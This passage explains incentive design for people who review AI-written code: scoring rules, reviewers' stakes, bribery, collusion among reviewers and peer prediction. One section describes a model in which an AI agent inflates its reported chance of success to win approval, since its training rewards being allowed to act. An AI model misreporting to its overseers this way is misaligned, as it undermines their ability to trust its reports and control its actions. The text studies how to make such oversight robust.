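Usually the reviewer's stake doesn't grow with each percentage point. The reviewer instead gains a fixed sum if the change ships, which happens if the flag is below a threshold. Suppose a rewrite now costs the company $500 while a faulty release still costs $1,000, so the company releases changes flagged below 50%. A reviewer who thinks a fault is 60% likely only has to report just under 50% to get the change released. With b at $10, this lowers the reviewer's expected pay by about 10 × (0.6 − 0.5)² = $0.10, so any gain above that is enough to make passing the change worthwhile. A reviewer who thinks a fault is 90% likely would need to gain more than $1.60.

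| Reviewer's belief | Cost of passing the change, Brier score | Cost of passing it, logarithmic score | Company's expected loss from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0.10 | $0.20 | $100 |
| 75% | $0.63 | $1.31 | $250 |
| 90% | $1.60 | $3.68 | $400 |
| 100% | $2.50 | $6.93 | $500 |

A reviewer who is certain that a change is faulty gives up only $2.50 by passing it. The prospect of further work can easily be worth more than that. If a reviewer has a contract worth $20,000 a year, and sending back one change lowers the chance of renewal by just a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected loss is already $2. Auditors are in much the same position when the firm they audit chooses and pays them.

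The logarithmic column is higher mainly because its unit is worth more. If the company halved b for that score, a reviewer who sees a 60% chance of a fault would again need 10 cents to lie, and one who sees a 90% chance would need $1.84. The score's unbounded penalty hardly matters here, because a dishonest reviewer never has to report a probability near zero, but it does matter when the threshold is low. If a faulty release costs a hundred times as much as a rewrite, the threshold is 1%, and a reviewer who sees a 90% chance of a fault has to claim near-certainty that the code is sound. With b at $10 for both scores, that lie costs $7.92 under the Brier score and $38.21 under the logarithmic one. At a threshold of 0.1%, the figures are $8.08 and $58.92. No lie can cost more than b under the Brier score, while the logarithmic cost keeps rising as the threshold falls, though a reviewer with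 little money may be unable to pay it.

### Taking the stake out of the payment

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, works out what a principal should do when it knows an expert's stake in its decision. In his example, a mayor will rent a banquet hall for a ceremony if the chance of rain is high enough, and otherwise hold it in the town park. The only forecaster in town is related to the hall's owner. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the forecaster gains by exaggerating the chance of rain whenever the honest estimate is slightly below the mayor's threshold.

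Boutilier's remedy is to pay the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. He proves that a payment makes honesty optimal for every belief if and only if it has this form, so a payment that ignores the forecaster's stake must fail for some beliefs.

Suppose a reviewer at the software company belongs to the product team and gets a $1 bonus for each released change. The company pays the usual Brier amount but deducts $1 whenever it releases a change. A reviewer who believes a change has a 60% chance of containing an error expects $7.60 from flagging it honestly. Reporting 49.9% would get the change released, but the expected Brier payment would fall to about $7.50 and the deduction would cancel the bonus. The company could instead add $1 for each change it sends back. This would have the same effect on the reviewer's choice, but the company would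 pay to offset the bonus.

The deduction can make reviewing unattractive. If the bonus is $8, a reviewer who believes 49% expects a Brier payment of $7.50 and a deduction of $8, and so expects to owe the company 50 cents. The bonus more than makes up for this, but the reviewer might collect the same $8 by declining the job if the company would release the change unreviewed. Boutilier's stricter condition for participation prevents this by requiring that honest reporting leave the expert at least as well off as they would be under any decision the principal might make without a report. Here, adding a flat payment of 50 cents per change is enough. He concludes that a principal should look for experts whose interests match its own, or whose stakes are small compared with what the decision is worth to it.

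The reviewer doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, as long as the company's decision can be confirmed afterwards. Keeping the threshold secret is a poor substitute for the deduction, because a reviewer who can guess roughly where it lies still gains by shading flags near it. The main difficulty is often that the company doesn't know the stake. Boutilier shows that a rough estimate does limited damage. If the company's estimate of the bonus is off by at most 10 cents, the reviewer can't gain more than 10 cents by lying, and with b at $10 the flag moves by at most 10 points. But even a 10-point error at the threshold can cost the company $100 on a single change.

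He also recommends making the penalty for misreporting steepest near the threshold, since a lie that does not change the decision does no harm. One way is to add 1% of the company's costs to the Brier charge, so the reviewer pays another $10 for a faulty release and $5 for a rewrite. A reviewer who believes a change is faulty with probability q then expects to pay an extra $10 × (q − 0.5) for passing it. That is $1 at 60%, ten times the Brier penalty alone, and $4 at 90%.

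Boutilier assumes the outcome becomes known whichever decision the principal takes. But a company that rewrites a suspicious change may never learn whether the original was faulty. Later work on decision markets, where forecasts determine the action, found that strict properness in that case requires a decision rule that gives every action some chance of being taken. The company's weighted tests need a positive chance of testing every flag for the same reason.

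### Raising the bar instead

Lovén and Tarkoma ask what a principal can do when it can't deduct the stake. In their model, the reporter is an AI agent that states how likely its own proposed action is to succeed. A strictly proper score rewards the agent for accuracy, and an approval rule determines whether it may act. The agent gains from approval because its training rewards it for being allowed to act. The training has already fixed the score, so the principal controls only the approval rule.

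It was already known that an agent with a stake in approval misreports when approval depends on the report. Lovén and Tarkoma add that the principal creates this conflict by trying to approve the right agents. The principal wants to approve every agent above some break-even chance of success and no agent below it. If the chance of approval rose linearly with the report, every agent would inflate its report similarly, and the principal would still approve some bad actions and refuse some good ones. Sorting agents correctly requires the chance of approval to rise steeply over part of the scale, which leads some agents to inflate their reports to get past that part. So if approval is not worth too much to the agent, the principal's best approval rule is never linear, and honest reporting is never the agent's best response to it.

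The principal can still make the right decisions by setting the bar higher than its break-even point. Lovén and Tarkoma call the correct bar the reserve. It is the report at which an agent exactly at the break-even point would lose as much in score by exaggerating as it would gain from approval. For the Brier score,

reserve = break-even + √(value of approval / size of the score payment).

In the paper's running example, the break-even chance of success is 40% and the ratio is 0.09, so the reserve is 0.4 + √0.09 = 0.7, or 70%. Agents below 40% report honestly because they would lose more by exaggerating than they would gain from approval. Agents between 40% and 70% all report 70%, and those above 70% report honestly. The principal approves everyone who reports 70% or more, and these are exactly the agents whose true chance of success exceeds 40%.

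When a reviewer gains from a low flag, the company should lower the threshold for release. Suppose the company's threshold is 50%, b is $10, and the reviewer gains $0.90 if the change is released. The ratio of the stake to b is again 0.09, so the company should release only changes flagged at 20% or lower. A reviewer who believes a change has a 45% chance of being faulty loses about $0.63 by reporting 20% but gains $0.90 from the release, so she reports 20% and the company releases the change. A reviewer who believes the chance is 55% would lose $1.23 by reporting 20%, so she reports 55% and the company sends the change back. The company makes the same decisions as it would with honest flags, and it doesn't need to know how many changes are faulty.

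The company does need to know the reviewer's stake. If the stake is really $1.60, the bar at 20% lets through changes that the reviewer thinks are up to 60% likely to be faulty. If it is only 40 cents, the company rewrites changes with a 40% to 50% chance of error that it should have released. The flags are also much less useful for other purposes. The reviewer reports every belief between 20% and 50% as 20%, so if the cost of a faulty release doubles, the company can't apply a new threshold to its old flags. Lovén and Tarkoma make the same distinction between a report used only to grant or refuse approval and one that other people also use, such as a triage score that a clinician reads.

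Under the Brier score, the reserve can't go below a flag of zero. With b at $10 and a threshold of 50%, flagging zero costs a reviewer at the threshold $2.50 on average, so no reserve can deter lying when the stake is larger. At the company's original 20% threshold, the limit is only 40 cents. The logarithmic score has no such limit. With the same b, a 20% threshold and a $2 stake, its reserve is a flag of about 3.5%. The company could instead keep the Brier score and reduce the expected gain from lying by releasing only some of the changes. With a 50% threshold and a $5 stake, it would release a random half of the changes flagged at zero and rewrite everything else. A reviewer at the threshold would then gain $2.50 on average from lying, the same amount that lying costs under the score. The company would release no change that the reviewer thinks is more likely than not to be faulty, but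 it would rewrite half of those the reviewer thinks are probably sound.

The calculation also applies to people because it requires only a scored probability, a decision that depends on it, and a reporter who maximises expected income. But a human reporter's stake in the decision is harder to learn. The designers of an AI agent can estimate, and partly set, how much its training rewards approval relative to accuracy. A human reviewer's stake comes from outside, may be secret and differs between reviewers, so a single bar won't suit them all. However, a company can deduct money from a reviewer's pay, as Boutilier proposes. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, such a deduction would make the reports honest without improving any decision, as long as a reserve exists.

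### What the other side would pay for silence

So far the stake has been fixed. When the AI's developer offers it, the amount depends on what a favourable flag is worth to the developer, who can offer more if the reviewer refuses. Economists have studied this problem among police officers, inspectors and foremen.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes two ways to keep enforcers honest. One is to monitor them and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that a corrupt enforcer risks losing a valuable job. If a reviewer can get $2 for passing a change and one such deal in twenty is detected, the job has to be worth at least $40 more than the reviewer's next best option. Becker and Stigler point out that the employer can recover the extra pay by charging an entrance fee. The other way is to give enforcers a share of the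 compensation that victims claim, so that an enforcer who ignores a violation loses money too.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) adds the supervised party as a player. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faulty parts to the principal, but can forge evidence to understate it. If the principal can see every payment between the two, a flat salary is enough to get an honest report, because the engineer gains nothing by lying. If the worker can reward the engineer secretly, a flat salary no longer works, because lying helps the worker and doesn't reduce the engineer's pay. Docking the engineer's pay for reporting faults makes matters worse. The two will agree on whichever report brings them the most money in total and split it.

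In Tirole's extreme case, the principal observes only that the parts have arrived. The engineer's report is then worthless however much the principal pays for it, so the principal does better not to hire an engineer. The report regains some value if the principal later observes something related to true quality and can make the engineer's pay depend on it. For the software company, the verdict serves this purpose. Without verdicts, a reviewer loses nothing by lying, however large b is. The same is true if the developer can also pay the engineers who deliver the verdicts.

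With reliable verdicts, the company can calculate how large b has to be. Suppose each change sent back costs the developer $200 in lost business, so it would pay a reviewer up to $200 to pass one. To be proof against the deal, the score the reviewer would lose has to be at least as large:

b × (belief − threshold)² ≥ $200.

At a 50% threshold, b must be $800 for a reviewer who is certain of the error, $1,250 for one who is 90% sure and $20,000 for one who is 60% sure. The required b grows without limit as the reviewer's belief approaches the threshold, so no budget is large enough to protect every flag. Even a b of $1,250 would be too expensive, because the calibrated reviewer from the earlier example would collect about $1,166 per change, or nearly $1.2 million a week, to guard against errors that would cost the company $100,000 if it released them all.

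An entrance fee, as Becker and Stigler suggest, would reduce the wage bill. The company could charge $1,100 per change in advance, which leaves the same reviewer with about $66 on average. But the reviewer would lose more than $1,000 each time a change flagged at 2.5% turned out to be faulty, which would happen about 20 times a week. Few reviewers could bear such losses, so the limit is now the reviewer's wealth.

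Giving the reviewer a share of the company's losses, in the spirit of Becker and Stigler's other proposal, works better near the threshold. Releasing a change with a 90% chance of error costs the company $400 more than rewriting it, so a reviewer who bears half the company's losses would lose $200 by passing it, which matches the developer's offer. At 60%, releasing the change costs the company only $100 more. Even a reviewer who bore all the company's losses would take the $200, and so would the company if the developer offered it the money openly. Tirole similarly argues that collusion does the principal no harm when a supervisor who doesn't mind risk takes over the principal's whole financial interest, although in most of his examples the supervisor can't bear that much risk.

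Harsher penalties for the developer don't solve the problem. A $1,000 fine for each change the company sends back also raises what the developer will pay to avoid the fine. In *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) observe that bribes weaken deterrence because they are smaller than the penalties they avoid, and that raising the penalty may not make up for this. They find that it can be worth spending money to detect and punish bribery even if some continues, since the risk of punishment adds to the offender's costs.

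Rewards for reporting also have an upper limit. Polinsky and Shavell note that such rewards make bribes less attractive, because an enforcer who stays silent gives up the reward, but they also consider enforcers who extort money from innocent people or frame them. If the company paid a flat $200 for every change sent back and the developer offered nothing, a reviewer with b at $10 would report a probability of error above 50% for every change, since doing so falsely costs only $2.50 even when the code is perfectly sound. The reward has to depend on the verdict and penalize false alarms, as a share in the company's losses does.

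Agarwal and colleagues analyse a basic game between a solver and an auditor. At equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, a heavier penalty on the solver makes the auditor check less often and leaves the error rate unchanged. A larger reward for catching errors does lower the error rate. The equilibrium is unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting both players' rewards, and they choose the two sets together because the players might collude.

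The developer could also pay the reviewer not to read the code. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to such deals and find that the principal can ignore them if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Such a deal might cost the developer very little, because with b at $10, reading earns the calibrated reviewer at most 23 cents more per change than flagging the base rate.

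Reducing a reviewer's stake in the verdict may therefore cost less than paying enough to outweigh it. Tirole argues that long relationships make secret deals easier to enforce, since most hidden rewards are favours rather than cash, and favours take time to repay. He suggests this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and rotate civil servants between posts. If a company assigns and rotates reviewers itself, the developer has less to offer them, but the company loses reviewers who know the system well.

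## Theory of agreements among reviewers

Rotating reviewers also separates them from one another, which matters because reviewers can profit from a joint lie even when the developer offers them nothing. Suppose three people review each change and the company pays each of them the usual Brier amount of $5 × (1 − (p − y)²), where p is the flag and y is the verdict. For one change, they put the chance of an error at 10%, 20% and 90%. They compare notes before submitting and all agree to report the average, 40%.

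| Verdict | Total Brier charge, honest flags | Total Brier charge, all at 40% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.46 | 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 | 0.38 |
| Clean | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.86 | 3 × 0.16 = 0.48 | 0.38 |

With $5 at stake, the group earns $1.90 more whether or not the change is faulty. Each reviewer can take what they would have earned by flagging honestly plus a third of the gain, about 63 cents, so nobody loses by joining. The company pays the extra $1.90 and also loses a warning. If its policy is to send back any change that at least one reviewer flags at 50% or more, it would have sent this change back had the reviewers flagged honestly, but now it releases the change.

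This is arbitrage, a joint misreport that raises a group's total payment whatever the outcome. The group can avoid the suspicion that three identical flags might raise, since flags of 35%, 40% and 45% would still save 0.375. It also doesn't have to use the average. Any shared flag from 31% to 53% earns the group more than honest reporting under either verdict, so the company can't infer the reviewers' beliefs, or even their average belief, from the flags.

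### Why every strictly proper rule allows arbitrage

Simon French pointed out in 1985 that Brier's rule rewards such agreements, as does any other rule whose score is a concave function of the report. Chun and Shachter proved that every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event rewards them whenever the group's members disagree.

The proof uses Savage's construction, in which each flag selects a tangent to the convex curve G and the payment is that tangent's height at 1 or 0, depending on the verdict. Three honest flags select three tangents, and the group's average payment is the average of these three lines, which is itself a straight line. Its slope is the average of the three slopes. The slope of G rises steadily from left to right, so at exactly one point q, somewhere between the lowest and highest belief, the curve has this average slope:

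G′(q) = (G′(p₁) + G′(p₂) + G′(p₃)) / 3.

If all three reviewers report q instead, each receives the tangent at q. This tangent is parallel to the average line, so the gap between the two lines is the same everywhere. At q, the new tangent touches the curve, while a tangent drawn at any other point lies below the curve. The new tangent is therefore above the average line, and the group gains the same amount under either verdict. The gain is zero only if all the members hold the same belief.

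Adding up the gaps at q gives the size of the gain:

gain = Σ [G(q) − G(pᵢ) − (q − pᵢ)G′(pᵢ)].

For the Brier score, the slope of G at p is 2p − 1, so q is the average of the reviewers' beliefs, and the gain is the sum of their squared distances from q. In the example, beliefs of 10%, 20% and 90% give a shared flag of 40% and a gain of 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.38. For the logarithmic score, the slope is the log odds of p, so the log odds of q are the average of the reviewers' log odds. The same beliefs then give a shared flag of about 38.6% and a guaranteed gain of 1.17, using natural logarithms.

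The Brier gain from agreeing depends on the squared distances between reviewers' beliefs, so it is largest where they disagree most. Chun and Shachter give the example of two people who believe 20% and 80%, who gain nine times as much by agreeing on 50% as two people who believe 40% and 60%. Three reviewers who believe 2%, 3% and 4% would gain a tenth of a cent in total at the company's rates, so they have little reason to collude. Reviewers are most tempted to collude on disputed changes, where one of them may have seen something that the others missed.

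If the company uses only the plain average of the flags and pays by the Brier score, a group that reports its average belief costs the company extra money but does no other harm. Chun and Shachter note this exception, which also covers weighted averages when the group uses the same weights. Otherwise the company loses information. It can't see that the reviewers disagreed, which might have been a reason to call in a fourth reviewer. It also can't learn which reviewers to trust, because those who always submit the same flag always get the same score.

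The reviewers may not know that they are taking part. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each forecaster as if it had passed the forecast on, and submits something else. A staffing agency could do the same to the software company by paying each of its reviewers the Brier amount for their own flag, submitting 40% three times, and keeping the $1.90. The reviewers would be honest, and the agency would not need to know anything about code.

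### Making reviewers compete

A company might try to stop reviewers from gaining money as a group by colluding. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) propose paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. The company could apply this rule to reviewers' Brier scores, perhaps with a flat fee on top. A reviewer can't change the others' scores, so the rule is still strictly proper. Apart from the fee, the payments always add up to zero, so the panel as a whole can't gain by colluding.

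A smaller group does. Suppose c of the n reviewers collude and their joint misreport raises their own scores by a total of D. It also raises the averages that the company subtracts from each member's pay, but only partly, because each of those averages includes the outsiders. The group's net gain is

D × (n − c)/(n − 1).

This is positive for every group that leaves out at least one reviewer, as Chun and Shachter prove for competitive rules in general. If the three reviewers in the example sit on a panel of five, they gain 0.38 × 2/4 = 0.19, or 95 cents. The company pays the same total, so the gain comes from the two honest reviewers, who lose about 48 cents each and may decide that the work isn't worth it. Chun and Shachter also show that in a large pool with equal stakes, the total gain is greatest when half of the forecasters collude, since a bigger group has fewer outsiders to take money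 from.

A reviewer can sometimes exploit a competitive rule without accomplices. Chen, Devanur and colleagues, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, found that in a well-known family of these rules a participant can guarantee a profit by choosing a prediction within a certain range. Suppose two reviewers flag a change at 10% and 90%. Their average Brier charge is 0.41 under either verdict. A third reviewer who flags 50% is charged 0.25 and so earns 0.16, or 80 cents, for certain. A reviewer who had read the code could expect to earn more by reporting honestly, but the third reviewer can make this profit without reading it, just by guessing correctly that the other two disagree.

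Market scoring rules, which pay each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, are open to collusion too. Chun and Shachter prove this for the case where an outsider reports just before each member of the colluding group and the group's reports don't influence the outsiders.

### Giving up some precision

With only two reviewers, the competitive rule solves the collusion problem, because the only possible group is the whole panel. With three or more, a contract has to withstand collusion by every possible subgroup, and Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper contract could do this.

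Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, found that arbitrage is easy to prevent if the principal accepts a weaker rule. One such rule is the yes-or-no payment that charges $1 for a false flag and $4 for a miss, which puts the threshold for flagging at 20%. A group can't rearrange its flags to gain under both verdicts, because each added flag earns it more after an error but loses it money after a clean verdict. Freeman and colleagues prove that when a principal scores everyone separately by the same proper rule, arbitrage is impossible only if the rule offers at most two payment schedules, such as one for flagging and one for not flagging.

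Since 30% and 90% both count as a flag in this scheme, the reviewer has no reason to distinguish them. The scheme therefore suits only a company whose threshold stays fixed.

Freeman and colleagues also consider paying every reviewer the score of the median flag. In the example the median is 20%, so all three reviewers receive the score for 20%. A group that moves the median raises everyone's pay under one verdict and lowers it under the other. No reviewer gains by lying, but many could lie without reducing their pay. The reviewer who believes 90% would earn the same for any flag above 20%, and a reviewer who never opened the code would be paid the same as the others. If the average replaced the median, reviewers would have a reason to exaggerate, because the one who believes 90% could pull the average closer to that belief by reporting 100%.

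The two schemes work better together. Freeman and colleagues add a small share of the median score to the yes-or-no payment, which keeps arbitrage impossible and rewards reviewers for being on the right side of the threshold. For every possible lie, some set of flags from the other reviewers would now make the liar regret it. The share has to be small because a large one can make arbitrage possible again. In their example, a rule pays $1 for leaning the right way and adds the full Brier score of the median. If three people would honestly report 100%, 100% and 0%, they can all report 50% instead and raise their total from $1 to $2.25 under one outcome and from $5 to $5.25 under the other.

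They also found a strictly proper contract that prevents arbitrage, provided that every flag stays between some small limit ε and 1 − ε. With T for the total of all n flags, and k for an even number, each reviewer receives

(T − n/2)ᵏ + k(y − p)(T − n/2)ᵏ⁻¹.

A group's combined payment depends only on the sum of its members' flags. If k is larger than (n + 2)/(2ε), raising that sum always increases the payment after an error and reduces it after a clean verdict, so the group has no sure gain.

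The difficulty is that k must be large. For five reviewers whose flags must stay between 10% and 90%, k has to exceed 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³ units. Multiplying every payment by a small constant makes the contract affordable but removes the incentive for most reports. If five honest flags of just over 10% are worth $1,000 to each reviewer on average, five honest flags of 30% are worth about a millionth of a cent. A queue in which 1% of changes are faulty would need flags as low as 1%, so k would have to exceed 350.

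The contract also makes pay useless as a measure of skill. When the flags add up to less than half the number of reviewers, as they usually would if errors are rare, reviewers with higher flags earn more than those with lower flags, even if the change turns out clean.

### A contract without sure gains

The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden settled Chun and Shachter's question in 2021 with a strictly proper contract that prevents arbitrage for any flags from 0% to 100%. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, sets out the proof. Let t be the probability that a reviewer gave to what turned out true, which is p after an error and 1 − p after a clean verdict. Let w be the average probability that the other reviewers gave to it. The payment, with scores half the size of Neyman's, is

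−(1 − t)² + (n − 1)²(1 − w)² + a × w,

where a is a constant that must be either negative or at least 2(n − 1)². The first term is the ordinary Brier charge. The reviewer can't affect the other two terms, so the contract is strictly proper.

To see why no group can be sure of a gain, set a to exactly 2(n − 1)². The last two terms then add up to (n − 1)²(1 + w²). The company can subtract the flat amount (n − 1)² without changing anyone's incentives. With R for the total probability that the other reviewers gave to what turned out true, the payment becomes

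R² − (1 − t)² = (T − 1)(T + 1 − 2t),

where T = R + t now stands for the total over all the reviewers. The factor T − 1 is the same for everybody, so the payments are easy to add up. A group of c members who together gave probability s to the true outcome receives

(T − 1) × (c(T + 1) − 2s).

If the outside reports are fixed and total o, the payment depends only on s and rises with it at the rate 2 + 2(c − 1)o + 2(c − 2)s, which is positive for any group of two or more. A group can therefore earn more after an error only by giving more total probability to an error. This lowers the total probability it gives to a clean verdict by the same amount, so the group would earn less after a clean verdict.

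Each reviewer's pay depends heavily on the other reviewers' flags. With three reviewers, (n − 1)² is 4, and with five it is 16. If a reviewer's own accuracy is worth at most $5, the R² term can add as much as $20 on a panel of three and $80 on a panel of five. Neyman's proof also covers events with more than two outcomes, for which the smallest allowed positive value of a is larger.

In the opening example, the three reviewers' reported probabilities of an error add up to 1.2, and they still do if all three report 40%. Their combined payment is 0.84 units after an error and 3.84 after a clean verdict, with or without the agreement. The contract has removed the reward for merging their flags, but merging them costs the group nothing. Someone who wanted the 90% flag to disappear could persuade the reviewers to merge their flags for a few cents.

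### Gains in expectation

Even when a contract rules out a guaranteed gain from collusion, reviewers can still expect to gain from it on average. Suppose the three reviewers all believe that a change has a 30% chance of being faulty. Under the version of the contract just described, each expects 1.27 units, or $6.35, if they all report honestly, and 2.5 units, or $12.50, if they all report zero. If the change proved faulty, each would owe $5 for the false report instead of 65 cents, but all three still think lying is a good bet. The company would then see three reports of zero risk for a change that every reviewer considers risky.

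Neyman gives a starker example, in which a is only slightly below zero and everyone on the panel is certain of the same outcome. Each expects to earn almost nothing if they all report this truthfully, but (n − 1)² − 1 units if they all report certainty in the opposite outcome. If reviewers are sure that a change is faulty but all report certainty that it is clean, each expects to earn $15 on a panel of three and $75 on a panel of five.

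Neyman calls a joint misreport expected arbitrage if at least one member of the group expects it to raise the group's total payment and no member expects it to lower that total. The group can always share the money in a workable way by giving each member what their honest report would have earned, plus an equal share of whatever the group gains or loses by lying.

Under separate Brier scores, three reviewers who agree on 30% would expect to score worse by reporting zero. The new contract therefore protects the company against reviewers who disagree, but gives those who agree a reason to misreport. Since reviewers would agree about most changes, the company could easily be worse off.

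The yes-or-no payment avoids both problems. A group can alter its total payment only by altering how many of its members flag the change. If fewer flag it, someone who thought flagging was worthwhile has stopped, and that person expects the group to earn less. The same argument works in reverse if more flag it. The only exceptions involve a member whose belief is exactly at the threshold. But this rule isn't strictly proper, and Neyman left open whether any strictly proper contract for more than two people can prevent expected arbitrage.

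Edwards (2024) claimed to have found two such mechanisms in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*. Both use a random component to keep experts from coordinating dishonest reports in advance. Edwards withdrew the paper on 25 November 2024 without giving a reason in the public record. As of December 2026, Neyman's question appears to remain open.

The claim fails for groups that include some of the panel but not all of it. On a panel of n, each of the other reviewers is equally likely to be a given reviewer's partner. Averaged over the possible pairings, the reviewer therefore receives

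own score − average score of the other reviewers.

Under the competitive rule, any group of two or more reviewers can gain by coordinating their reports, unless the group includes the whole panel. Take a panel of four on which the three reviewers from the example all report 40%. Two of them will be partners, and their payments will cancel. The third will face the outsider. Averaged over the draw, that person's score is higher than under honest reporting by a third of 0.38, or about 0.127, whatever the verdict. The group can lose on a particular draw, for instance if the reviewer who believes 90% faces the outsider and the change is faulty. But the draw doesn't depend on the code, so each member expects the group to gain about 63 cents in total, whatever that member believes about the change.

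### Outside money and the whole panel

Competitive rules also make a panel cheaper for the developer to bribe. Suppose three reviewers are certain that a change is faulty, and the company releases a change unless at least one reviewer puts the probability of a fault at 50% or more. Under separate Brier scores with $5 at stake for each reviewer, the panel would lose about $3.75 in total if all three reported just under 50%. Under a competitive rule it would lose nothing, because the payments add up to zero whatever the reviewers report. A developer that stands to lose $200 if the change is sent back could then bribe all three reviewers for a few cents.

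Mixing the two kinds of payment doesn't help much. If the company subtracts only half of the other reviewers' average score, the panel's gain from merging its flags falls by half, but so does its loss from passing a change it knows to be faulty. The company could instead compare its reviewers with people they can't contact, such as a second panel at another firm. The first panel would then lose money by lying together, though it could again profit from merging its flags.

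### What a group needs

According to Freeman and colleagues, colluding forecasters must know one another, tell one another what they believe and transfer money among themselves. The company could interfere with any of the three.

A strictly proper rule helps to break up agreements. Suppose the reviewer who believes 90% has promised to report 40%. Secretly reporting 90% would raise that reviewer's expected score by 0.25, or $1.25, so the others have little reason to trust the promise unless they can check it. The company can make checking harder by keeping individual flags private and paying in monthly totals, because one broken promise is hard to spot in a payment that covers several hundred changes.

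Members also have to tell one another the truth. Chun and Shachter study a group that is paid by the Brier score, submits the average of its members' private reports and divides the gain in proportion to their stakes. Honesty within the group is an equilibrium if each member expects the others' average belief to match their own. In that case, no member does better by lying to the others if the others are honest.

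Colluders who don't trust each other to share the money can use smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) points to these contracts as a way to make binding commitments in networks where observers report on a source. Except in special cases, it finds no payment scheme that makes honesty a strict equilibrium and also withstands observers who collude with the source. The corresponding danger for the software company is an agreement between the reviewers and the AI's developer. A staffing agency needs neither trust nor smart contracts to enforce collusion, because it already collects the flags and pays the wages. The company can remove that control by collecting the flags directly from the reviewers and paying them itself.

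Keeping reviewers apart can make their flags less accurate. Freeman and colleagues note that forecasting projects often have people talk in small groups before they report, which can improve forecasts but also lets people collude. If three reviewers discuss a change and all come to believe a probability of 40%, their identical flags are honest, but the company can't distinguish them from collusion. It can avoid much of this problem by collecting a private flag from each reviewer before any discussion and another afterwards. The first flags show where the reviewers disagreed, provided that they hadn't already talked elsewhere.

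Random assignment reduces how often colluders review the same change. If 10 people in a pool of 100 have an agreement and the company draws three reviewers for each change, at least two of the 10 will share a panel on about 2.6% of changes, or 26 of the 1,000 in a week. All three reviewers will belong to the group less than once a week on average. The protection weakens quickly as the group grows. With 30 colluders in the pool, at least two will share a panel on 21% of changes.

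Hiding reviewers' names gives limited protection against collusion, because colluders can recognise a shared change from its code. Any of them can describe the change in a private chat and see who else is reviewing it. The company could vary the order in which people receive their work and set short deadlines, so that one colluder has often submitted a flag before another sees the change. Specialised code is harder to protect because few people can review it. If only six reviewers know a system and three of them collude, at least two of the three will be on half of all panels, however carefully the company draws them.

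## Theory of scoring reviewers against one another

Every payment described so far depends on a verdict, but some errors will never get one. The software company's engineers can test whether a change makes the program crash, but not whether its design will make the program hard to maintain in five years. The company can still have several people judge each change separately and base each person's pay on what the others report, an approach called peer prediction.

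### Forecasting the other reviewer

Suppose 10% of changes have a design flaw. Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, read each change separately and answer "error" or "no error". Each notices a problem in 80% of flawed changes and imagines one in 10% of sound changes, so each sees a problem in 17% of all changes. When Ana sees one, the chance that the change is flawed rises from 10% to 47%, and the chance that Ben also sees a problem rises from 17% to 43%.

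If the company paid Ana for agreeing with Ben, she would earn the most by answering "no error" even when she had found one, because Ben would still be more likely than not to answer "no error". *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes the same problem among eBay buyers who rate sellers. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreement would discourage an honest complaint.

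Their remedy is to turn Ana's answer into a forecast of Ben's. From the three rates above, the company can calculate that an honest "error" from Ana implies a 42.9% chance of "error" from Ben, and an honest "no error" implies 11.7%. Once Ben answers, it applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast. If Ben is honest, Ana's expected Brier penalties are as follows:

| What Ana sees | What she answers | Implied forecast of "error" from Ben | Expected charge |
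|---|---|---|---|
| A problem | Error | 42.9% | 0.245 |
| A problem | No error | 11.7% | 0.343 |
| No problem | No error | 11.7% | 0.103 |
| No problem | Error | 42.9% | 0.201 |

Lying in either direction adds (0.429 − 0.117)², or about 0.098, to the charge, which costs Ana 49 cents with $5 at stake. She doesn't have to do this arithmetic herself, as long as she trusts the company to do it properly.

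Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. Miller and colleagues prove that payments with this property exist whenever different impressions of an output lead a reviewer to different forecasts of the other reviewer's report, as they almost always do.

The incentive to read is much weaker than the incentive to be honest. If Ben reads the code and reports honestly, Ana earns only 8 cents less per change by answering "no error" without opening it than if she also read the code and reported honestly. If the effort of reading a change is worth $1 to her, the company would have to raise the stake from $5 to about $60 to make reading worthwhile. Miller and colleagues propose scaling up the payments to encourage effort. They mention that staff at the news site Slashdot noticed moderators rating comments faster than anyone could have read them.

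The company also has to know what the reviewers know. If Ana has learned that the AI is bad at payment code and the company hasn't, the company's forecast of Ben's answer will differ from hers, and she may score higher by misreporting. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the rates from past ratings where possible, and otherwise asking reviewers for their general expectations before they see the output.

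### Agreement without information

Suppose Ana and Ben both answer "no error" every time. The company forecasts an 11.7% chance of "error" from each of them and it never happens, so each is charged only 0.014 and earns $4.93 per change, compared with an average of $4.36 for honest reviewers. If Ana alone answered "error" on a change, her pay for it would fall to $4.08. Always answering "no error" is therefore an equilibrium too, and it pays better than honesty, takes no work and gives the company no information. Always answering "error" is a third equilibrium, but it pays only $3.37. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will choose, and laboratory experiments have looked at how groups coordinate.

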